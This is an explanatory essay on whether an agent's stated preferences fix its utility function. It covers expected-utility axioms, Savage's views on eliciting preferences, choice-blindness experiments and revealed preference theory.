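# Whether Stated Preferences Determine a Rational Agent's Utility Function

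## What a utility function is and what the dispute is about

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent's preferences can be described as maximizing the expected number. Economists use such functions to model buyers and investors, and philosophers use them to spell out what makes a choice rational. People disagree about how to establish which function a given agent has. Some would ask the agent, some would watch what it does, and others hold that both speech and behavior are signs of something in the agent's mind.

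In May 2011, users of LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality, argued about this. In *Rationalists don't care about the future*, PhilGoetz (2011) argued that an agent which maximises expected utility, and discounts later utility at a steady rate, has almost no reason to care what happens in the far future. He dismissed as vacuous the reply that anyone who thinks they care about the future does care about it. "Everybody thinks they care about the future; yet few act as if they do," he wrote, adding that a feeling of caring is not especially strong evidence about anyone's utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site, replied: "Rational expected-utility-maximizing agents get to care about whatever the hell they want." PhilGoetz conceded that if an agent explicitly declared that it cared more about the universe a thousand years from now than about the universe tomorrow, he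 had "no firm basis" for calling that irrational. He then partly withdrew this concession because nobody was likely to build such an agent.

The two were partly addressing different questions. Yudkowsky's line is about which values a rational agent may have, and standard theory supports him, since none of its axioms is about any particular outcome. The remark about feelings is about how anyone knows which values an agent does have. A reader can agree with Yudkowsky that an agent may care about the year 3011 and still doubt that a particular person who claims to care really does. In conceding, PhilGoetz moved from what the agent *says* its values are to what they are without addressing the difference.

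### Preferences and the axioms

A preference is one agent's ranking of one option above, below or level with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. PhilGoetz's imagined agent states a preference when it puts the year 3011 above tomorrow. "I care about the future" does not yet state one, because it makes no comparison. It leaves out what the speaker would rank below the future.

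What the agent is ranking also matters. Economists usually take the options to be bundles of goods, while most philosophers take them to be propositions about how the world might be. The encyclopedia gives the example of someone ranking a batch of wood against a crate of bricks. Her ranking will depend on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture, so an observer who sees her take the wood may still not know what she wants it for.

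If every option were certain, the numbers in a utility function would record an order and nothing more. Someone who likes tea better than coffee and coffee better than water could have 3, 2 and 1, or just as well 100, 2 and 1. The gaps between the numbers begin to mean something only when the agent also ranks gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

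EU = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here each o is an outcome, p its probability and u(o) its utility. Theorists differ on what the probabilities are. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician L. J. Savage (1972) took them to be the agent's own degrees of belief. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took them to be objective chances (*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

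Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that an agent whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility. A gamble, in the definition that Abram Demski gives on the Alignment Forum, is either a plain outcome or a probability distribution over a finite set of other gambles. In plain words the four axioms are:

1. Completeness. Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
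2. Transitivity. An agent that ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
3. Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C, with the right chance of each, is exactly as good to it as B.
4. Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of A to the same gamble with B put in A's place.

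Completeness is the axiom that philosophers most readily give up as a requirement of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality constrains the judgments an agent has but does not require it to have a judgment about everything. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that an agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms. These gaps affect what we can learn from an agent's stated preferences. Suppose someone cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. If further reflection would lead her to one particular answer, questioning her is a way of finding it. If several answers would fit her other preferences equally well, questioning her may create the preference it was meant to discover. She may also never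 reach an answer because the two losses are so unlike each other.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. A collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap that gets her a stamp she prefers. She brings A to a dealer, who sells her C for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She leaves with the stamp she brought and thirty cents less. A critic can reject either of the argument's two assumptions, which are that stamps and money combine into a single ranking and that she will still pay something for every preferred swap, whatever she has already spent.

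Continuity means that no outcome is so bad that the agent would refuse every chance of it, however small, for the sake of an ordinary gain. Independence is closely related to Savage's sure-thing principle. Savage's example is a businessman considering whether to buy a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he buys without knowing who will win. Savage knew of no other principle of decision outside logic that people accept so readily, except possibly the assumption that preferences form an ordering. People break these axioms in practice, but the theorem is about an idealised agent that never does.

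For such an agent, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks gambles exactly as the agent ranks them, and it is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit. If u represents the agent's preferences in this way, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit likewise have different zeros and units, but the warmer of two rooms is the same on both scales, and so is the ratio of one temperature difference to another.

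### A standard gamble

Take a hot man who would like a swim best, then a shower, then a glass of beer. (The man is Savage's; the numbers that follow are not.) Set the utility of the swim at 1 and that of the beer at 0, which the theorem allows, because zero and unit are free. Now offer him either a shower for certain or a gamble that yields a swim with probability p and a beer otherwise. At p = 0.5 he takes the shower and at p = 0.9 he takes the gamble. By continuity there is a probability in between that leaves him indifferent. Say it is 0.7. Then:

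u(shower) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

He would therefore give up the shower for an 80% chance of a swim. If the scale ran from 10 for beer to 60 for a swim, the shower would be at 45, and every prediction about his choices would stay the same. Squaring the original numbers, however, changes the predictions. The order of the three outcomes stays the same, but the shower falls to 0.49, so he should prefer a 50% chance of a swim, which he has just turned down.

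The 0.7 reflects the man's willingness to take risks as well as his liking for showers, so it does not mean that a shower gives him seven tenths of the enjoyment of a swim. It also cannot be compared with another man's 0.7, because each man's scale has its own zero and unit.

The arithmetic is the same however the figure was obtained. The man may have said that at 70% he would not mind which he got, or an experimenter may have offered him real swims and showers and noted what he took. But the two methods do not give quite the same information. When asked, he can name the point of indifference himself. If he instead picks the shower when the chance of a swim is 65% and the gamble when it is 75%, his choices show only that the utility of a shower is somewhere between 0.65 and 0.75. No single choice can show that he is indifferent, because an indifferent man still has to take something. Savage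 saw this difficulty and suggested adding a very small bonus to one option to see whether the choice went with the bonus. He admitted that this partly begs the question, since the tester must already know what this person would count as a small bonus. But he found it "especially objectionable" to let the person settle the matter by introspection.

### Preferences come first

In the theory, the shower gets a higher utility than an even chance of a swim because the man ranks it above that gamble, so the higher utility is not the reason he chooses the shower.

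Until around 1900, economists largely agreed that people decide by the pleasure they expect, and that a person preferred X to Y because X gave more of it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and argued that social scientists should use only rankings. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, found ways to recover magnitudes from preferences. This brought numbers back into the theory, but preference was now the basic notion and utility was derived from it. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference itself by choice, without reference to the mind.

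Oscar_Cunningham, a commenter on PhilGoetz's 2011 post, also argued that people calculate utility functions from preferences and not the other way round, at least to a first approximation. This counts against PhilGoetz's claim that a conflict between gut instincts and a utility computation is usually a sign that the person is being irrational. A utility function summarises preferences, so if it conflicts with them, the natural conclusion is that someone has drawn it up wrongly. The exception is an agent whose preferences break the axioms. No utility function fits such an agent, and some of its preferences would have to change before one could.

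PhilGoetz could have answered, however, that *Rationalists don’t care about the future* takes its discount rate from returns on investment, which reflect what investors choose. So the conflict may be between two kinds of evidence about people's preferences, the trades they make and the concern they profess. The theorem doesn't help decide between them, because it starts from a given preference ranking.

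### Savage on how to question an agent

In a passage about probability, Savage took up the problem of where the ranking comes from. He considered three ways to find out which of two events a person thinks more likely.

One way to find out which of two events a person considers more probable is to ask them. Savage thought statisticians were right to dislike this method. Many of them doubted that "more probable to me" is clear enough to need no analysis. Even if it is, Savage wondered what the answers had to do with how a person acts under uncertainty. He had no interest in a state of mind that shows itself only in speech. If it also shows itself in other conduct, an observer can, at least in principle, test for it by looking at that conduct.

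In Savage's example of a test, a man has just taken two eggs from his icebox, one brown and one white. The questioners offer him a dollar if the egg he picks turns out to be good. They also promise to replace both eggs with good ones whatever happens, so only the dollar is at stake. If he bets on the brown egg, he thinks it is more likely than the white one to be good. Savage described such behaviour as "expressing, and giving meaning to" the man's judgment.

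Or one can ask the man what he *would* do if someone made him such an offer, which is a hypothetical choice question. Savage considered this method a compromise for a scientist who wants to predict behaviour, since it is cheaper than a real test but less rigorous. He thought it was just the right method for a person who wants to check their own decisions for consistency.

The passage applies to preference with little change, because betting on the brown egg means preferring one act to another. Savage's test of belief was therefore already a test of preference. He had made the same point about preference itself a few pages earlier. For him, preferring one act to another loosely meant that one would choose it if only those two were available. He thought it very important that, at least in principle, a person's preference between acts should be settled by decisions between them rather than by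 answers to introspective questions.

Savage acknowledged that testing preferences is difficult. Real choices with real consequences take time and money, and they raise moral and legal problems. Mosteller and Nogee made sure that every subject in one of their experiments would come out ahead financially, and kept this from the subjects. Testing also has a logical difficulty. If the hot man may choose freely among a swim, a shower and a beer, he takes the swim, and nobody learns how he ranks the other two. Asking him afterwards to choose between a shower and a beer doesn't help, because he is then choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. Savage reported a solution he got from W. Allen Wallis, in which the man ranks all three, the experimenter draws two of them at random, and the man gets whichever of the two he ranked higher. His ranking looks like a stated preference,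 but he has to live with the result as he would with any other choice, so asking and testing are hard to tell apart in this case.

Savage approved of the hypothetical question because of his view of what the theory is for. He accepted that his postulates could be treated as a rough prediction of how people behave, but he mainly used them to check his own decisions, much as one uses logic to check one's beliefs. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt as uncomfortable as if he had contradicted himself, and when he compared the three preferences, he found that he no longer held at least one of them. He did not see how he could refute someone who felt no such discomfort and said that the postulates offended their taste.

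Like Savage, each reader of the 2011 post was trying to work out what they themselves valued. By his standard, they did not have to wait for a chance to rescue the far future. They could ask themselves whether they would give up a tenth of their income to prevent a disaster five centuries away. That is a better question than "Do I care about the future?", which invites readers to report a feeling and doesn't specify anything they would have to give up. PhilGoetz considered claims about what he would do weaker evidence than what he actually did. Savage also considered such claims weaker evidence than conduct for anyone trying to predict behaviour.

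### Two senses of "determine"

The question of whether stated preferences determine a utility function can mean two things, and Savage's phrase about "expressing, and giving meaning to" a judgment covers both.

"Determine" can mean "constitute". Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances makes a promise rather than reporting one that already existed. If statements determine utility functions in this way, then an agent values whatever it sincerely says it values, and it cannot be mistaken about this. "Determine" can also mean "provide enough evidence to work something out". A thermometer determines the temperature of a room in this sense, although the room would be just as warm without it. If statements are evidence of this kind, their reliability depends on the agent's honesty and self-knowledge, and a good reason to doubt either is a reason to look for other evidence.

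PhilGoetz used the evidential sense when he called a feeling of caring weak evidence. His concession about the agent that declares its values is easiest to read in the constitutive sense, as if the declaration itself determined what the agent values.

The same distinction applies to choices. On Samuelson's proposal, choices constitute preferences, so an agent cannot choose against its own preferences. Someone who takes choices as evidence of preferences can allow for slips, ignorance and weakness of will. A person who thinks that preferences consist in what an agent would choose may still regard an honest answer to a hypothetical question as excellent evidence of what the agent would choose. Such a person would deny that statements constitute a utility function, but might well accept that the statements of an honest agent that knows itself are enough to work one out.

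## The view that an agent's own statements settle what it values

In the strong form of this view, an agent's sincere and coherent declaration of its values fixes its utility function, so nothing it does later could show the declaration to be false. PhilGoetz came close to this position when he made his concession about the agent that declares its values. In the weaker form, an agent's statements are the best evidence of its values, and outweigh its conduct when the two conflict. Most arguments for the strong form support only the weaker one.

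### The case for taking the agent's word

Yudkowsky was right that the axioms don't dictate what an agent prefers. An agent that ranks the survival of one beech tree above the survival of Europe violates no axiom, as long as its other rankings are consistent with this one. An observer may find the ranking monstrous but cannot use the theory to correct it.

An agent's statements can be detailed enough to determine its whole utility function. An agent concerned with ten outcomes can name the best and the worst. For each of the other eight, it can then state the probability at which it would be indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with that probability and the worst otherwise. If the agent obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and the worst outcome is assigned a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, these probabilities are the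 utilities of the other eight outcomes.

So the theory provides no standard for criticizing the values that the agent declares. But the agent may not have those values, since a false declaration can be just as coherent as a true one. Defenders of the view therefore need a reason to think that an agent knows, or decides, what it values.

Ordinary conversation suggests one argument for this view. When someone says she would rather have tea than coffee, her hearers may suspect that she is being polite or has confused two words, but if they accept that she is honest and knows what she is saying, they have little left to dispute. They would not give the same weight to her opinion about her own blood pressure. Philosophers call this special standing first-person authority, and they explain it in different ways. On one account, she can look inward and see what others have to guess, an idea that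 Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, traces to Descartes. On another, she has authority because she forms the preference herself. If a friend asks whether she would rather spend August in the mountains or by the sea, she thinks about the two places rather than about herself, and in reaching an answer she forms the preference she then reports. Only this second account supports the strong view that an agent's statements settle what she values. It fits considered preferences better than cravings, since a man can conclude that water is better for him and still want whisky more.

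In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist Amartya Sen (1973) complained that revealed preference theory, which infers preferences from choices, undervalues introspection as a way of knowing oneself and conversation as a way of knowing other people. He thought economists exaggerated the difficulties of both and understated the difficulties of interpreting behaviour. One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better for himself by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two people who stay loyal may care about each other, or they may be selfish but act "as if they are maximizing a different welfare function" from their own, a phrase that Silva-Leander (2011) quotes from Sen in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*. They behave the same way in both cases, and the obvious way to tell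 the cases apart is to ask them. Their answers are still only evidence, because a loyal prisoner may think his motives are better than they are.

Some preferences concern things that the agent will never be able to choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions preferences over the outcomes of a lottery, which are real although nobody can choose between winning and losing. Buying a ticket is at least some evidence that the buyer would like to win. If a man wants his language to survive into the twenty-fourth century, there may be no purchase that gives similar evidence. People can influence some events after their death by writing wills and endowing colleges, but only the small part of the later world that their money can affect.

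Living people's spending also reveals little about how much they value public goods. A family can show what a larger kitchen is worth to it by paying for one, but nobody can buy a private share of a city's clean air, and a person who contributes nothing breathes the same air as her neighbours. The same problem arises with a wilderness that she wants to exist but will never visit. If officials counted only what people spend, they would value such things at or near zero.

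Economists developed a survey method, contingent valuation, to fill this gap. Interviewers describe a specific change, such as a programme to protect a stretch of coast, and explain how people would pay for it. They then ask each respondent whether she would vote for it at a given cost to her household, and vary the cost between respondents. Suppose 70% would vote for the programme at $10, 50% at $30 and 20% at $100. The median household then values it at about $30. The value is "contingent" on the hypothetical arrangement that the interviewer describes. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989, the state of Alaska commissioned such a survey of households across the United States, most of which had no dealings with the affected coast.

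The method uses questions about hypothetical choices, not about how warmly people feel about the coast. It assumes that respondents can weigh money against the good in question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that environmental economists disagree about how far environmental damage and monetary loss are comparable. A respondent who thinks they are not comparable may vote no at $30 without valuing the coast at less than $30. The method's users treat her answer as evidence of what she values and need not suppose that answering makes the coast valuable to her, so it makes sense for them to ask whether she would really pay.

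An agent that wants the theory's help with a decision has a further reason to consult its own judgment. A woman wondering whether to leave a secure job for a risky one abroad cannot infer her preference from her choice, because she has not chosen yet. She may never have faced a similar choice, and one she made years ago is evidence of what she preferred then. So she asks herself how likely success would have to be for her to go, which is the kind of question Savage recommended to people checking their own decisions. If she treated her considered answer only as further evidence of a hidden preference ranking, she would have no basis for deliberating. This is the best argument for giving an agent's own judgment a role that its past conduct cannot fill. But the argument applies to her only while she is deliberating, and an onlooker predicting what she will do can weigh her answer against her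 past choices.

### Reports, resolutions and ideals

Part of the view's appeal comes from the vagueness of the term "stated preference". A smoker might say that he would rather have a cigarette than go without, that from Monday he will put his lungs first, and that he wishes he did not want cigarettes at all. The first statement is a report of how he ranks two options now, and it is true or false. The second is a resolution. He makes it by declaring it, much as one makes a promise, and if he smokes on Tuesday he has broken it, but this does not show that he never made it. The third is an expression of an ideal, a ranking he would like to have but does not. Sen called this a "metaranking", and Silva-Leander quotes him describing it in terms of what a person "would like his preference to be".

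In "Rational Fools" (1977), quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), Sen objected that theorists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe his actual choices. A person's statements can distinguish some of these when choices alone do not. Silva-Leander models an agent with two rankings, one based on its own utility and the other on reasons it shares with a group. When this agent chooses x over y, an observer can conclude that at least one ranking puts x above y and that neither puts y above x, but not which ranking puts x higher. A diner who chooses lentils over steak can tell the waiter whether she dislikes meat or enjoys both dishes equally but objects to slaughter.

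Declaring a preference is not enough to have it. A utility function is supposed to represent the ranking an agent uses to weigh its options, and a person can hold an ideal for years without weighing anything by it. The opposite view is tempting because declaring a resolution is enough to make it, and something similar is true of endorsing an ideal. Someone who says "I care about the far future" could be reporting a ranking, announcing a resolution or expressing an ideal. If PhilGoetz's readers meant it as an ideal, they were telling the truth, even if he is right that few of them acted on it.

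### An agent that always acts against its word

Imagine an agent that says it ranks tea above coffee and coffee above water, and whose choices always run the other way. It takes water when it could have coffee, and coffee when it could have tea. It does the same with gambles, always picking the one that it has just described as worse. If the function u represents what it says, then −u represents what it does, because changing the sign of every utility changes the sign of every expected utility:

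p₁(−u(o₁)) + … + pₙ(−u(oₙ)) = −[p₁u(o₁) + … + pₙu(oₙ)]

Negating a utility function reverses its ranking of gambles by expected utility. If the original ranking obeys all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so does the reversed one. An agent could therefore state one ranking and choose according to the other, and both its statements and its choices would be coherent. An observer could not use coherence to determine which utility function is the agent's own.

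A defender of the strong view can say that the agent does value tea but something interferes with its acting on that value. People do act against their declared preferences, out of habit or compulsion, or because they are wrong about which pot holds the tea. We believe these explanations because such people also regret what they did, or act as they said they would on other occasions, or throw away their cigarettes to avoid smoking them. The imagined agent does none of this, and its declared ranking explains only its declarations, so the ranking would not have interested Savage. The defender may accept this and still use the word "values" for whatever the agent declares. But then the utility function no longer guides or predicts the agent's choices, which is most of what people want one for.

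The defender could instead argue that the agent is insincere or doesn't mean by "prefer" what other speakers mean. If a foreigner applied an unfamiliar word to every dish he pushed away, his hosts would not translate it as "delicious". This answer preserves the link between sincere statements and values, but it relies on conduct to determine which statements are sincere and what they mean. An agent's words would then settle what it values only if its conduct already fitted them reasonably well, which is a sensible position but no longer the strong view.

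### Choice blindness

An agent can also be sincere and fluent but mistaken. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people each looked at fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On three of the fifteen, he used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

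Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at once. Including those they reported afterwards, they caught no more than 26%. They did better when they could look for as long as they liked, but no better when the two faces were less alike. When they missed a swap, they usually explained a choice they had not made. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants praised features that only the substituted face had. Others gave reasons that fitted only the original, such as a smile, while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

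Vogel, whose thesis advisers included Johansson and Hall, treats the method as a way around first-person authority, because the experimenter knows which face the participant picked and can say that a sincere explanation is wrong. Vogel argues that people work out their own states of mind with the same abilities they use to work out other people's. In brain scans Vogel reports, inventing such explanations engaged regions also involved in thinking about other minds. That overlap doesn't rule out people also having some knowledge of themselves that others lack.

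By Vogel's count, at least 60 studies have replicated the effect, some with moral and political opinions. Detection rates vary widely. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014), a study in Singapore, used a computer in place of the card trick, and its 32 participants noticed 17% of swaps at once. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, participants caught 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones. The adolescents in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reported about a tenth of swaps at the time and more than half when questioned later.

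The gap between those two figures suggests that some people notice a swap and keep quiet. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this with a computerised task. They measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, and afterwards asked the participants to pick out the swapped pairs. With colour photographs, 41 people reported 56% of swaps at once and 92% either at once or later. Ten of them had said nothing throughout, and nine of those ten explained that they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. With black-and-white faces, 23 people reported 60% at once and 72% in all. Social pressure seems to matter too. Across three experiments in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that participants were more likely to report a mismatch when the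 experimenter seemed less reliable.

These results suggest that the original figures understate how often people notice the swaps, but they do not explain the effect away. When the swaps involved faces, the participants of Grassi and colleagues later identified only 20 of the 68 they had let pass, and some of those may have been guesses. Their pupils widened even at swaps they never identified, but this does not show that they knew what had happened. Vogel reports that people still miss many swaps when experimenters warn them beforehand, which politeness cannot explain.

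A preference between two strangers' faces is also about as weak as preferences get. Several studies that Vogel reviews found that people are more likely to notice a swap when their initial preference was strong. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate detected about 85% of swaps. So choice blindness is better evidence about passing preferences than about things a person has cared about for years, although replications with moral and political opinions show that it also occurs on serious matters.

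Someone who trusts self-reports can reply that people can be wrong about their reasons and still be right about their preferences. A man may know that he likes a tune but not know why, and if pressed he will invent a reason. Taya and colleagues found some evidence for this reply when they asked participants, after the choices were over, to rate each face separately. On average, people still rated the faces they had really chosen higher than the faces that had replaced them, by 0.38 standard deviations. The gap was 0.68 for pairs where nobody had asked for an explanation, and 0.91 where people had explained their real choice. When 25 participants rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gap was between 0.54 and 0.58 in all three conditions, so the swap had weakened the preference temporarily without reversing it.

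But the reply does not cover all of the participants' mistakes. A woman who defends the substituted photograph also claims that she preferred this face, when a minute earlier she preferred the other one. Defenders of the strong view could avoid calling her mistaken only by claiming that her ranking reversed when she spoke, and the ratings in Singapore count against that.

However, the experiment does not support trusting choices over words. Participants in the 2005 study did not get to keep anything they chose. They were asked which face they found more attractive and answered by pointing to a photograph, which is a way of stating a preference. So Johansson and colleagues were comparing a later statement with an earlier one. The earlier one deserves more trust because the participant made it with both faces in view.

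## The view that preference is a pattern of choice

When a person misreports a choice she made a minute ago, some economists would rely on the choice alone. They follow Paul Samuelson's 1938 paper. Economists had replaced pleasure with preference rankings, but a ranking is no easier to observe, and Samuelson wanted a theory of demand that mentioned only what people buy. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, quotes his aim of "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis".

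The phrase "revealed preference theory" has since come to cover several things. Economists use it for the mathematics that derives utility functions from records of choices. Some also use it for the view that choices are the only evidence economists should admit. The strongest claim, which Beck attacks, is that a preference is nothing more than a pattern in what someone chooses or would choose, so that choices constitute preferences rather than merely providing evidence of them. This claim is about "preference" as a technical term. An economist who accepts it can still use the word in its ordinary sense when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white, provided she keeps that sense out of her models.

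### From purchases to a utility function

A customer takes coffee when the alternative is tea, and tea when the alternative is water. Under Samuelson's test of consistency, the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who takes coffee when tea is on offer never takes tea when coffee is on offer (leaving ties aside). If the customer meets this test and is offered all three drinks, she can't take water, because she took tea over it, or tea, because she took coffee over it. So she takes coffee, and by the same axiom she must take coffee when water is the only alternative. Her choices put the drinks in a transitive order, which an observer can work out without asking her anything. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman sets out the general proof that whenever choices from a full range of menus satisfy the weak axiom, there is a complete and transitive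 ranking in which the options chosen from each menu are exactly those ranked highest on it.

The proof relies on a menu of three drinks and nothing else, and shops don't offer such menus. A shopper picks one bundle of goods out of all those she can pay for. If she could have afforded another bundle, economists call the one she took "revealed preferred" to it, a definition that Da Silva and Bonini (2026) give in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation*. With two goods, the weak axiom is still enough to rule out every cycle. With three it isn't. Suppose someone buys apples, pears and plums on three days, at different prices each day:

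| Prices of apples, pears, plums | Bundle bought | Cost of X | Cost of Y | Cost of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | X = (4, 1, 3) | 15 | 14 | 19 |
| 3, 1, 2 | Y = (3, 4, 1) | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Z = (1, 3, 4) | 14 | 19 | 15 |

A consumer spends 15 each day. When she bought X she could have afforded Y, when she bought Y she could have afforded Z, and when she bought Z she could have afforded X. These choices form a cycle, but no pair of bundles violates the weak axiom, because she could not afford X on the day she bought Y, Y on the day she bought Z, or Z on the day she bought X.

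*Rationality in Economics* describes the trouble with three or more goods as something Samuelson overlooked, but Beck's account suggests that he knew of it. Demand that comes from a ranking has a symmetry that the weak axiom doesn't guarantee. If a buyer is compensated for price changes, a rise in the price of tea affects her demand for coffee exactly as much as the same rise in the price of coffee affects her demand for tea. Samuelson wrote in 1938 that he could not see the missing condition as "really an important problem". In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length, and so showed that the theory of choices and the theory of rankings have the same implications for demand. Samuelson then said that this equivalence had been his aim from the start.

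Houthakker's result applies to an agent's whole demand function, meaning what she would buy at every possible combination of prices and income, which nobody has ever observed. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem about finite lists of purchases, which are the records economists do have. Such a list contains no revealed cycle exactly when it fits some utility function in which more goods always bring more utility. Without that requirement on the utility function, one that gave every bundle the same number would fit any purchases.

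Suppose a buyer of two goods chooses bundle A = (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and bundle B = (4, 2) at prices (2, 1). Each time, the bundle he chose cost 10 and the other would have cost 8. On the first occasion he could have bought B and had 2 left to buy more of something, so any sensible utility function that fits his choices must give A more utility than B. On the second he could have bought A and had 2 left, so the same function would also have to give B more utility than A, which is impossible.

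Change one purchase and the difficulty goes. Suppose that at prices (2, 1) he takes C = (2, 6) instead of B. It costs 10, and A would have cost 8, so C is revealed preferred to A. At the earlier prices C would have cost 14, which he didn't have, so his buying A then tells us nothing about C. Afriat's proof includes a recipe for building a function that fits. Writing x and y for the quantities of the two goods, one result is:

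u(x, y) = the smaller of x + 2y − 10 and 2x + y − 7

The function u assigns 0 to A and 3 to C. With 10 to spend at prices (1, 2), x + 2y can't exceed 10, so no affordable bundle has a value above 0. At prices (2, 1), 2x + y can't exceed 10, so no affordable bundle has a value above 3. Both purchases therefore maximise u, though many other functions would also fit them. Economists use functions of this kind to predict what a person will buy at unobserved prices.

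The theory of choice from menus and the study of purchase records differ in what they assume an observer can see. According to *A Unified Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Nishimura, Ok and Quah, 2013), most theorists assume that the observer sees every option the agent would be willing to choose from a menu, including ties. A receipt shows only the bundle the agent bought, so it doesn't reveal whether the agent was indifferent between that bundle and another. This is Savage's difficulty with indifference, and Afriat's theorem does not require a solution to it.

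A buyer whose purchases contain a cycle may be wasting a penny or half his wages, so economists measure the waste with an efficiency index, which also goes back to Afriat. For a given fraction e, a purchase counts as revealing a preference only over bundles that would have cost less than e times what the buyer spent. The index is the largest e at which no cycle remains. For A and B, when e is 0.9 the threshold is 9, and both preferences still count because the rejected bundle cost 8. At 0.8 the threshold is 8, so neither preference counts and the cycle disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, which economists read as the buyer wasting up to a fifth of his money. The buyer of apples, pears and plums does better, with an index of 14/15, or about 0.93.

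### Economics without psychology

Samuelson worried about measurement, whereas the economic theorists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer worried about the evidence from questionnaires and brain scans that psychologists and neuroscientists had begun to offer economists. Their 2005 paper, "The Case for Mindless Economics", argued that such evidence cannot refute an economic model, because economic models make no assumptions about the brain. "In the standard approach, the terms 'utility maximization' and 'choice' are synonymous," they wrote. They did not think psychology useless, as the blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (Noahpinion, 2015) acknowledges, and were happy for economists to take inspiration from it. But they wanted the finished model to include only what affects which option people choose, such as prices and incomes, and nothing about how they choose.

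This view may not accurately describe what economists do. Schipper (2009) argues in *How mindless is standard economics really?* that standard theory has content that no general choice procedure could reveal, and that economists already make meaningful use of evidence other than choices.

The game theorist Ken Binmore uses the term "causal utility fallacy" for the mistaken belief that the hot man chose the shower because it had higher utility. For Binmore, a utility function only describes consistent choice, and he applies this strictly to games. Sen's two loyal prisoners seemed to be people whose behaviour might not match their preferences. Binmore answers that if each of them would stay loyal whatever the other did, someone has written down the wrong payoffs, and the two were never in a prisoner's dilemma. His answer is consistent, but it makes the textbook result that rational players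 betray each other true by definition, since players who would do anything else are playing some other game.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma gives the most careful recent defence of this view in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). She doesn't deny that people's minds cause their choices, but she bases her case on how varied the causes are. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long calculation, and psychologists disagree about most of the details. Researchers have also fitted decision theory to the choices of rats and pigeons. If all these choosers respond consistently to what they believe or notice about their options, the same formal theory can describe them all, and an economist who reads mental states into it risks limiting it to creatures that deliberate.

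Beck answers that a theory can have this generality and still treat preferences as mental states. A functionalist identifies a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes, regardless of what it is made of. Anything that plays the role of a preference in a pigeon therefore counts as a preference. Dietrich and List hold a view of this kind in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. Given this reply, I don't think Thoma's argument is a reason to treat preferences as patterns of choice, though it is still a good reason not to build a detailed psychology into the theory.

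### Choices nobody faces and choices made in error

Taken literally, the definition implies that a person has no preference between options she has never had to choose between. Hausman thinks this alone would cripple economics, and uses Darcy's first proposal in *Pride and Prejudice* to show why. Darcy can propose or keep quiet. If he proposes, Elizabeth can accept, which he would like best, or refuse, which he would like least. To predict what he will do, a game theorist has to know how he ranks her acceptance against her refusal. But Darcy never chooses between those two outcomes, because Elizabeth makes that choice.

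Binmore and others therefore define preference by what an agent *would* choose. Hausman replies that nobody can observe a choice that nobody makes. It is no easier to observe whether King Charles would keep the United States in NATO, if it were up to him, than whether he would like it to stay, and the evidence for both is the same. This is an objection to Samuelson, who wanted to avoid the unobservable. It is a weaker objection to Thoma, whose reasons concern generality. Defining preference by hypothetical choices also brings the view closer to Savage's hypothetical questions.

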